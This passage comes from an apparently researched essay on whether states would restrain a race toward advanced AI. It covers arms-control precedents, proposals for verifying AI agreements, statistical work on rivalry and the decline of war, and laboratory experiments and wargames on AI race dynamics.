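Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. If so, the successful bans on blinding lasers, seabed nuclear weapons and military bases on the moon are weak evidence that governments would limit a technology they expect to be decisive.

States have sometimes limited weapons they valued, though they have rarely abolished them. Battleships were the most prestigious weapons of their time when the great powers limited them in 1922, and long-range missiles were central to both superpowers' strategies when they were capped in 1972. In both cases, states accepted equal or agreed numbers, which preserved the balance between them and saved money. If a technology could give one side a permanent lead, there would be no such balance to preserve.

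Restraint can also reduce a weapon's military value. Armies that do not train with a weapon or pay engineers to improve it will find it less useful, and historians may then conclude that it never had much potential. AI Impacts saw something similar with nuclear power. Opposition reduced construction, so engineers learned less about building plants cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build them. Nobody knows how effective biological weapons would now be if several rich countries had openly worked on them since 1969, though Soviet planners evidently thought they had considerable potential.

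Missing records could bias the evidence in the other direction, because a government that rejects a promising weapon at an early stage may leave only a memo. Historians are least likely to find these cases of restraint. The available cases are enough to reject the claim that states exploit every military technology as far as they can. But they include no clear example of all capable states declining even to research a weapon they believed would win wars.

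### Where AI belongs

Bans have worked best on particular weapons, but AI is a technology with many uses. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) compares it to electricity and the combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible. The same image-recognition methods can tag holiday photographs or pick out objects in drone video. According to Horowitz, if military uses remain close to commercial ones, they will spread quickly and nobody will keep a large first-mover advantage. If they depend on secret military research or on computing power that few can afford, the leaders may keep their lead.

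*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions to foundation models, the large general models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, finds that these models are highly integrated and that their military uses are usually hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. This problem arises at every stage, from the data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model to its deployment. Hickey thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling uses apart, though computers that model the climate can also run military simulations.

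Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings, and governments would fear that this access would expose other military and commercial secrets. The forecast is plausible, but it goes beyond their data, because they excluded components such as microprocessors and technologies that only enhance other weapons, such as electricity. Much of AI would be excluded on the same grounds.

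*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) says that civilian and military AI are inseparable and that verification would be impossible. It contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which it describes as separable and observable. Vaynman and Volpe reached nearly the opposite view of nuclear technology, supported by American intelligence reports from the 1950s and 1960s. Early work on a bomb looked almost the same as a peaceful programme, and it became observable only after states agreed to admit inspectors. The difficulty of observing AI today therefore does not prove that it will always be hard to observe.

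Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they argue that a project to build superintelligence is a narrower case. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and the economy would not yet depend on superintelligence because it would not exist. States could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by keeping the computers that train it away from those that run military AI. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the project would be among the easiest technologies to limit.

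The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is talking about all military AI and the other about a few enormous projects. The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's claim is that a superintelligence project may not be separate from ordinary business. Companies train the most capable models and sell access to them. If superintelligence arrives as the next version of a product, the chips, buildings and engineers used to make it will already have an economic role, even though the unfinished system has none. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is being used for. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge, in a footnote, the danger that developers might spread training across many sites or find methods that need far less computing power.

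### Whether anyone could verify limits on AI

Most detailed proposals would have inspectors count chips or computation instead of judging what a model is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computation in a model's initial training as a stand-in for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to measure danger directly. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, objects that counting and capping belongs to arms control, while competition in AI is about industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. But some of these inputs depend on physical objects that inspectors can count, such as chips, factories and power supplies, so inspections could start there.

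Limits on computation weaken as methods improve. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a training run at one-eighth of the legal limit could produce the system the limit was meant to prevent. States would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection and move the agreement closer to the dead zone. A limit on initial training alone would also fail to cover capabilities gained through later training.

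Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but not cap them. He thinks a training cluster of thousands of chips lies somewhere between a missile silo and a biotechnology plant, because it is large and uses a lot of power but may serve researchers, customers and intelligence agencies at once. To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Inspectors could also use this information to work out how fast the country can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

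His remedy is to design systems that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else, such as chips that can prove how they have been used without disclosing the training process. He says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. Better AI might not help, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from compliance data that looks harmless, including data a rival stored years earlier. He also points out that a state expecting a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rivals.

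Since 2025, researchers have worked out some of the engineering for verifying AI agreements, but no state has tried it on a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification, and notes that it is unclear how to combine mechanisms so that they cover one another's weaknesses. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development. That November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that included Chinese and Western scholars, examined verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They say that these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

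David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is much more pessimistic. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him saying on Fox News that, unlike with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and reports his view that China had already rejected slowing down. He is right that nobody has a working system to verify Chinese restraint. His comparison with the Cold War is less convincing, because the superpowers could not verify limits on missiles either until missiles became easier to tell from space rockets. Limits on AI could also become easier to verify if the most capable models continue to need conspicuous data centres, or harder, as with satellites, if they don't.

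How reliable verification must be also depends on the game states are playing. Imperfect inspections might be enough in Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, but a government that doubts the danger of superintelligence, or hopes to win outright, would need far more assurance and might refuse any agreement.

The precedents that campaigners choose can hide this difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would bar states from building superintelligence and put some AI infrastructure under international supervision. It cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. The protocol shows that states can act before a weapon spreads, but it needed no inspections and required its members to give up little. The nuclear inspections that began in the 1960s are a closer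 model for what the draft would require, and they left the existing nuclear powers with their weapons.

If limits on the technology prove impossible to check, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead. Trump and Xi took a similar approach in November 2026, when they agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. An outsider cannot easily see whether a human or a program chose a target. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that when rules govern behaviour, states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a drone strike, but it would be too late for a superintelligence that had escaped control.

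## Statistical evidence on rivalry, technology adoption and the obsolescence of war

The histories of particular weapons show that restraint is possible, but not how strongly rivalry pushes states toward new technology in general. Measuring that requires records of many countries over a long time. Testing the exploitation argument also requires records of war, because the argument makes an exception for a world in which war has become obsolete, and some scholars think such a world is coming.

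### Rivalry and the spread of technology

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tracked the adoption of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, electricity and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption by how much the number of units per person, such as kilometres of railway, grew each year. They stopped counting a technology once the country that used it most began to give it up, so that a country sending fewer telegrams because it had telephones would not appear technologically backward.

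Milner and Solstad's theory starts with domestic resistance to new technology. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and it usually threatens existing businesses, which lobby the government to keep it out. A government that feels safe can give in to the lobby, but one that fears its rivals has a reason not to. Milner and Solstad expect this fear to be greater when states are closer in strength. For example, if a state gains 5 points of strength from a technology and its rivals are spread evenly over 100 points, it passes about 5 percent of them. If they are spread over only 20 points, it passes about 25 percent.

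An index of how concentrated power was in each year combines states' shares of the world's population, city population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. It is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. When the index falls by one standard deviation, from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, the expected rate of technology adoption rises from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. Over twenty years, a country's use of a technology would roughly triple at the higher rate and grow to about 2.3 times its starting level at the lower one. This effect is larger than those of civil war, war between states or a change of political regime.

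The result held for great powers and minor ones, inside and outside Europe, and in the twentieth century alone. It also held when Milner and Solstad left out railways, or removed from the index steel and energy, which partly measure technology themselves. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, the association grew by about 20 percent. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This pattern is called Granger causality, and it shows only which change came first.

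There are good reasons to doubt that fear explains the whole effect. The index has one worldwide value for each year, so the main analysis compares only 188 years, despite its 82,567 observations. Other global changes in the same decades could account for part of the result. Adding one of these, the average level of democracy, to the yearly analysis cuts the estimated effect by about a third. The study's more direct measure of danger, the growth of military spending by neighbours and great powers, has a much weaker link with adoption. A one-standard-deviation increase in it goes with about 0.2 percentage points of extra adoption a year, compared with 1.3 for the concentration of power.

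The study covers twenty technologies that all spread widely, so it cannot show whether rivalry makes states adopt technologies they would otherwise have left alone. Milner and Solstad also did not find that these technologies were invented earlier when power was less concentrated. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that states follow their rivals in adopting a technology, but not that rivalry makes any state go first. They also think their theory may apply less well to the most advanced technologies, such as chipmaking machines, because a few leading states can restrict access to them.

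Sweden's first railways show how rivalry between states can push a government to adopt a technology. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years rejecting proposals to fund railways, and Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had twice failed to build them with private capital. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, a few weeks before a new session of parliament, and members soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The government gave a naval engineering colonel sweeping powers to build the main lines with defence in mind. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 percent of government revenue on railways.

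The military use of railways was already known, since reports on it had circulated in neighbouring Denmark for two decades. The new element was the urgency of defence. This fits the theory, though a war between great powers seems a more direct cause than how evenly power was spread, which had changed by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. Supporters of railways, who had been losing the economic argument for 25 years, also had an incentive to present them as a defence project. Whatever the exact cause, Sweden knew about a technology with an obvious military use and did little with it for a generation. Pressure from abroad eventually overcame the opposition at home, but only once a war had broken out.

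### Weapons before the industrial age

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) covered almost 10,000 years of history before industrialization. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies each society had, using 373 societies in 35 regions of the world. The technologies cover metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. They then looked for conditions in one century that predicted a region's military technology in the next.

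The technology a region already had was the best predictor of how advanced its weapons would be a century later. Regions also advanced further if they had iron and cavalry, if the world's population was larger, if they were near the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and if societies with related languages had advanced weapons. Productive farming helped a little, though this result was less reliable. The size of a state's population and territory and the sophistication of its government, infrastructure and money did not consistently predict better weapons.

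The Arabian Peninsula had no large states in the early first millennium, but it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around the year 300, as trade tied it more closely to the Persian and Roman empires. This supports Kenneth Waltz's view that competition makes rivals alike whatever their internal differences.

The Silk Routes carried ideas and goods as well as armies, and Turchin's team had no direct measure of how often or how fiercely societies fought. They leave measuring this to later research. A region could have caught up because it feared its neighbours, because it heard about their inventions, or because a better-armed neighbour conquered it and brought its own weapons. In the last case, the region's technology would rise even though the state that had lacked it no longer existed.

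The study also uses hundred-year time steps, so a ruler who rejected cavalry for fifty years before a successor adopted it may look no different from one who adopted it at once. That fits Allan Dafoe's suggestion that competition leaves few options open over long periods and many over short ones. Even on the scale of centuries, some regions temporarily lost military technologies.

### Whether arms races lead to war

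In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published figures that seemed to show a strong link between arms races and war. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those 28 ended in war. Only 3 of the other 71 disputes ended in war.

Paul Diehl replied in 1983 that much of this contrast came from how Wallace counted. Wallace had divided the world wars into pairs of states, so a single war appeared many times, and his index could register a race when only one side was arming. Diehl merged the linked disputes and counted a race only when both sides were building up. With these changes, only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars began without a mutual build-up.

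Susan Sample tried to reconcile the two in 1997. She found that before the Second World War, most disputes during a mutual build-up led to war, immediately or within about five years. After 1945 the pattern largely disappeared. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason, though much else changed at the same time.

These counts cannot show that arms races cause wars, because states also arm when they expect to fight. But they are evidence against the idea that an arms race must end in war. For the exploitation argument, this means that the pressure to follow a rival can last a long time without a war to relieve it.

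### The case that war is dying out

In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), the political scientist John Mueller argued that war between developed countries was becoming obsolete, as duelling and slavery had. Duelling ended because people came to see it as ridiculous, until an insulted man no longer considered it, and not because governments made it impossible or a better way of defending one's honour came along. Mueller thought that the First World War had begun to change European attitudes to war in the same way, and that the Second happened largely because Hitler was exceptionally determined to fight. He regarded nuclear weapons as essentially irrelevant to the peace that followed, because the memory of two world wars would have been enough to deter the great powers, most of which were fairly content with what they had.

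If Mueller is right, the premise that war remains possible can stop being true while anarchy continues, without a world government or treaty. But his analogy with duelling has a weakness, because men who gave up duelling lived under governments that could punish anyone who attacked them. A state that gives up war has no such protection against a state that has not.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued more broadly that violence of nearly every kind had declined over centuries. He credited stronger governments, trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers and the spread of reasoning. He saw the absence of war between great powers since the Korean War, part of what historians call the long peace, as part of this decline. He did not claim that the decline had to continue.

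It is hard to confirm that trade and alliances reduce war. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier analysis of both, using wars as the outcome instead of lesser military disputes, and found no clear effect of either. But wars are so rare that a study of this kind could easily miss a real effect.

Optimism about peace has also looked premature before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote that wars had long "been becoming less frequent" and that Britain had been at peace for nearly forty years, except for the recent Crimean War.

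### Why a long peace need not be a trend

Wars vary widely in size and come at irregular intervals, so forty or even eighty years without a great war is not strong evidence of change. Lewis Fry Richardson, whose equations for arms races appeared earlier, also studied the sizes and dates of wars. He concluded that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

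The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both claims in 2018 on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) sets out the results. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 deaths, the best-fitting power law implies that about 30 percent of wars that reach a given death toll also reach ten times that toll. So of wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 percent would reach 100,000, 9 percent a million and 2.6 percent 10 million.

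Averages are almost useless for a distribution like this. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would record many tiny people in a row and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

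| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The interval between large wars doubled after 1939, but this could have happened by chance. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62 percent of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Eleven percent contained a cluster as violent as that of 1914 to 1939.

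The 62 percent figure is the chance of finding such a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. Someone who already had a reason to expect a change around 1940 could test that period alone. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10 percent. This is more favourable to the long peace, but still above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

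Clauset then estimated that the quieter pattern would have to last about another hundred years after 2003 to become convincing. Even with no large wars at all, it would have become convincing only a few decades sooner. If the risk has stayed constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War is 43 percent per century.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view from a much longer and rougher record. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 deaths, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, but the intervals varied enormously. If the risk were constant and matched that average, any 70-year period would have a 47 percent chance of passing without such a conflict.

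Neither study proves that the risk has stayed the same. Cirillo and Taleb wrote in 2015 that their data gave no evidence for or against a structural change. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which restates the same work, Taleb makes the stronger claim that the risk "has not been decreasing". Their evidence supports the 2015 statement much better, because very large wars are so few that even a substantial fall in the risk would be hard to detect. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but not dramatically.

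### Arguments over how to count

Some of the disagreement is about whether to adjust war deaths for population. Pinker divides deaths by the number of people alive at the time, which makes recent wars look smaller. This is a sensible way to measure one person's risk of dying in a war, but Clauset objects that it is a strange way to study what produces wars, because it implies that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. A government's risk of having to fight is more useful for the exploitation argument, and that risk does not fall just because the population grows.

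The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tried to measure something closer to this in *Only the Dead* (2019). He compared the number of times states used force with the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought. A world with more states has many more pairs, but most of them, like Bolivia and Chad, have no occasion to fight. He found no long decline in the rate at which states started conflicts, which generally rose until the end of the Cold War and then fell. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. By his estimate, a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 percent chance of becoming as deadly as the First World War, relative to the populations fighting it. If a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, as Clauset calculated, the chance of at least one such war in a century is about 65 percent.

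Other statisticians do see a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) estimated that the distribution of battle deaths most likely shifted in 1950, with less deadly wars afterwards. Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the two periods clearly differed.

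The results from Clauset and Nygård's team can both be right, because Clauset concentrates on the largest wars while Nygård's team models wars of every size. The typical war may have become smaller while the chance of a catastrophic one stayed much the same. A government deciding whether it can safely fall behind a rival cares most about the risk of a catastrophic war.

A real turning point should also appear at roughly the same date whatever the method, but Hjort's own 2018 analysis of the same wars put it in 1965 instead of 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds evidence about how often certain words appear in print, an idea that came from Pinker. This could narrow the range of dates, but it depends on people's vocabulary and the deadliness of war having changed at the same moment, which the paper calls a strong assumption. Writers might change their language decades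 after a war, or without any change in what their governments do.

### War and military spending in 2025

A release from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, *UCDP* (2026), counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. It also counts a record 65 conflicts involving at least one state. Thirteen of these were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people.

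The same caution applies to these counts as to the long peace, since two years of increases do not show that a new age of war has begun. Uppsala's definition of a conflict requires only 25 battle deaths in a year, so a border clash and the war in Ukraine each count as one. The conflicts are also not independent. PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, links several of them to a single regional struggle involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

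The war between Russia and Ukraine differs in size. It killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 alone, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. One such war in the two decades after 2003 is consistent with the lower rate of large wars from 1940 to 2003, and it does not rule out the higher rate before 1940. But it does show that large wars of conquest can still happen in Europe.

Military spending is a better guide to what governments expect, and its growth shows that they are planning for war, whatever the underlying risk. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), world military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, which was 41 percent more in real terms than in 2016. As a share of world output, it rose from 2.2 to 2.5 percent. American spending fell by 7.5 percent, mainly because Congress approved no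 new military aid for Ukraine, but spending in the rest of the world grew by 9.2 percent.

### Rare, deterred or not contemplated

If the optimists are right about the statistics, whether the pressure to exploit technology eases depends on the reason for the peace. War may be rare but still possible. It may be deterred, because states expect to lose more than they would gain. Or states may not contemplate it at all, neither fearing an attack from one another nor preparing for one. Only in this last case is war obsolete in the sense that would ease the pressure.

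States have less reason to arm when war is rare, but they still have some. A weapon might cost 1 unit a year and raise a state's chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points. If the chance of war is 2 percent a year, the weapon is worth buying when the state values winning over losing at more than about 167 units. If the chance falls to 0.2 percent, that threshold rises to about 1,667 units. The state would then do without many marginal weapons, but it might still buy one that could decide whether it survived.

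The difficulty with a nuclear peace is that it depends on the weapons, so deterrence can even strengthen the motive to arm. Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make states cautious, since nobody can miscalculate the result of a nuclear war as badly as Europe's governments miscalculated in 1914. He concluded that a gradual spread of such weapons might be welcome. The absence of direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union fits this view, but it also fits Mueller's view that they would not have fought even without nuclear weapons.

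Nuclear weapons have not stopped their owners from fighting on a smaller scale. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 and fought in the mountains of Kargil the following year. In May 2025 they fought again, with aircraft, drones and missiles. The record is also too short to show that deterrence is safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent each year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war.

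As Fearon's model of armed peace suggested, states that rely on deterrence have to keep paying for it. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to its Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines, according to SIPRI. These submarines deter an attack only if an enemy cannot find them, so any technology that might reveal them or hide them better is worth exploiting, even to a government that wants only peace. States can therefore race continuously in military technology without going to war.

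### States that do not plan to fight one another

The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues named the third condition in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They defined a security community as a group of people with "real assurance" that they will settle their disputes without fighting. Some have a single government, as the United States does. Others consist of independent states, and Deutsch's group found these easier to create and maintain. Communities of independent states matter most here because their members live under anarchy and have still stopped preparing for war with one another.

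Scandinavia is the best example of war becoming obsolete between rivals. Denmark and Sweden fought repeatedly from the fifteenth century until 1814, when Sweden also fought Norway and forced it into a union. When Norway broke away in 1905, both sides moved troops to the border, but they negotiated and agreed to create a neutral zone and dismantle Norwegian border fortresses. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the disputed Åland Islands to Finland, although most islanders spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden. Sweden accepted the decision even though the League had no army to enforce it.

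Rivalry also affects how states respond to each other's weapons, so the same capabilities can set off a race in one relationship and cause no concern in another. When Sweden worked on a nuclear bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, Norway and Denmark did not start their own programmes in reply, because they did not think the Swedish bomb would be used against them. According to SIPRI, military spending in 2025 grew by 49 percent in Norway, 46 percent in Denmark, 24 percent in Sweden and 17 percent in Finland. Increases of this size would alarm rivals, but the Nordic countries welcome one another's, and in 2023 their air force commanders agreed to work toward operating as a single force.

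One objection is that such peace depends on a powerful protector. Western Europe's security community formed after 1945 under American protection, and France might have been much slower to accept West German rearmament without American troops in Germany. If so, the United States supplied some of the authority that anarchy lacks, as it did when it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes.

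Outside protection does not explain the Nordic peace well. Norway and Sweden settled their dispute in 1905, more than forty years before NATO existed. Britain, France, Germany and Russia guaranteed Norway's territory in 1907, after the two sides had chosen not to fight. The Nordic countries also had no common ally during the Cold War, when Denmark, Norway and Iceland belonged to NATO, Sweden was neutral, and Finland had a treaty with the Soviet Union. Protectors may have helped the Nordic countries survive, but they were probably not the main reason these countries stopped fighting one another.

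It is harder to show that the Nordic security community could do without arms against outsiders. Sweden kept large forces throughout the Cold War and wanted a nuclear bomb as a defence against the Soviet Union. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A common danger may also make old quarrels between neighbours matter less, though Norway and Sweden stayed at peace between 1905 and 1939 with no single enemy in common. The Nordic states no longer see one another as possible enemies, but they still have a reason to exploit new military technology because they see Russia as one. A security community would end that pressure only if it included every state able to threaten its members.

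Outsiders also struggle to tell when states have reached this condition. In 1930 the US armed forces approved a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada, although the two neighbours had not fought since 1815 and had left most of their border undefended. The plan was a staff exercise that shaped few decisions about weapons, so it is probably weak evidence of what either government expected. It is more dangerous to conclude that states have reached this condition when they have not. The political scientist Amitav Acharya described ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as an emerging security community, but two of its members, Thailand and Cambodia, fought each other in 2025.

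The community that includes the United States and its allies has come under strain as well. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. SIPRI attributes the growth of European military spending partly to the war in Ukraine and uncertainty about American guarantees. Countries that had relied on an ally's weapons for protection are now buying more of their own.

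## Experiments, wargames and simulations with language models

Experiments can test whether people behave as models of arms races assume. Experimenters set the payoffs and the likelihood that players will meet again, then change one condition at a time. This lets them compare the same two rivals under different conditions, a comparison the historical record doesn't allow. However, the players are seldom officials and lose little if a race goes badly.

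### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory

Experimenters usually call restraint "cooperation" and racing "defection". In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan tested whether people would cooperate with a pre-programmed opponent when chance decided after each round whether the game continued. The probability of another round acted as the discount factor. Even when that probability was almost 90 percent, only 36 percent of players cooperated in the first round.

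Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 later papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. These participants played the whole repeated game many times, which gave them a chance to learn. For the payoffs in the 1978 experiment, the pooled data imply these rates of cooperation in the first round:

| Experience | 10% chance of another round | 50% chance | 90% chance |
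|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experienced players cooperate much more when the game is likely to continue, as the theory predicts. Beginners hardly respond to this at all, and they may be the better guide to governments, which have never been through a race for superintelligence and may go through only one. If so, expecting a long future would restrain governments less than the formal models suggest, but expecting a short one would also weaken cooperation less.

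People also depart from the theory in both directions. When the discount factor was too low to support cooperation, 34 percent of beginners cooperated anyway, though the share fell to 14 percent by the seventh game. When it was high enough, only 49 percent cooperated by the seventh game.

Part of the reason is that cooperating is risky even when it can be an equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects, then defecting for ever. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector. Cooperating is the better choice if the player's confidence that the other will cooperate is above

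(1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.5, the lowest that supports restraint, a player would have to be certain that the other will cooperate. At 0.6 the player would need to be 50 percent confident, and at 0.9, 6 percent. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore a kind of stag hunt, in which cooperation depends on trust as well as patience.

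The experiments support this. In one treatment, the required confidence was about 5 percent, and 86 percent of players cooperated in the seventh game. In another, the discount factor was well above the minimum, but the loss from misplaced trust was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. The required confidence was therefore 80 percent, and very few players cooperated. An arms agreement that each side would rationally keep can thus still fail because neither side will risk cooperating first.

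All these players could see exactly what the other had done, so the pooled results don't show how detection affects cooperation. Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette tested this in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009) and found that cooperation fell as the signals about other players' choices became less reliable, which agrees with the models.

### Arming and striking first

A few experiments come closer to the security dilemma. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi gave paired players a button that cost its user a little money and the other player much more. Nobody could profit by pressing it, and a player who was attacked could no longer strike back. People pressed it far more often when their partner had a button too, so fear alone made some of them attack.

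In Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas's experiment, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014), rivals could share a prize or fight for a lasting advantage. Participants fought more often when the game was likely to last longer, since victory was then worth more. This fits Fearon's model, where the winner of a war no longer has to arm. A long future can encourage an attack if one victory settles the contest, even though it supports restraint if cheating brings a temporary gain.

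### An AI race for a few pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a technology company. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The leader at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

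Winners could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Players' general taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

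The rules help to explain this. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safety would get 59 units each. Two players who never chose it could expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was at its lowest setting, 27 at the middle setting and 7 at the highest. Mutual safety was much better in the two riskier versions, but a single unsafe choice would beat a rival who always played safe. Even in the riskiest version, that choice brought only a 10 percent chance of a setback and was worth about 99 units on average. A small breach was therefore tempting even when an all-out race was not, as with careful racing in the earlier model of a pause.

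The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The effect of falling behind depended on what the players had just done, and in the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses behind either result in advance.

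A setback in this experiment hurt only the winner, so the experiment tests whether people will risk their own winnings to get ahead. It leaves out the shared catastrophe that makes an AI race a stag hunt in some models.

### Wargames with AI companies and states

In a wargame, players act as governments or companies in an invented crisis, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the wargame Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

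Each turn covers about two years. Teams choose up to two policies and decide how to spend their research capacity, openly or in secret, without knowing what the other teams are doing. The facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Research advances through a series of capabilities that ends in something like AGI, and a final roll usually decides whether the system is safe.

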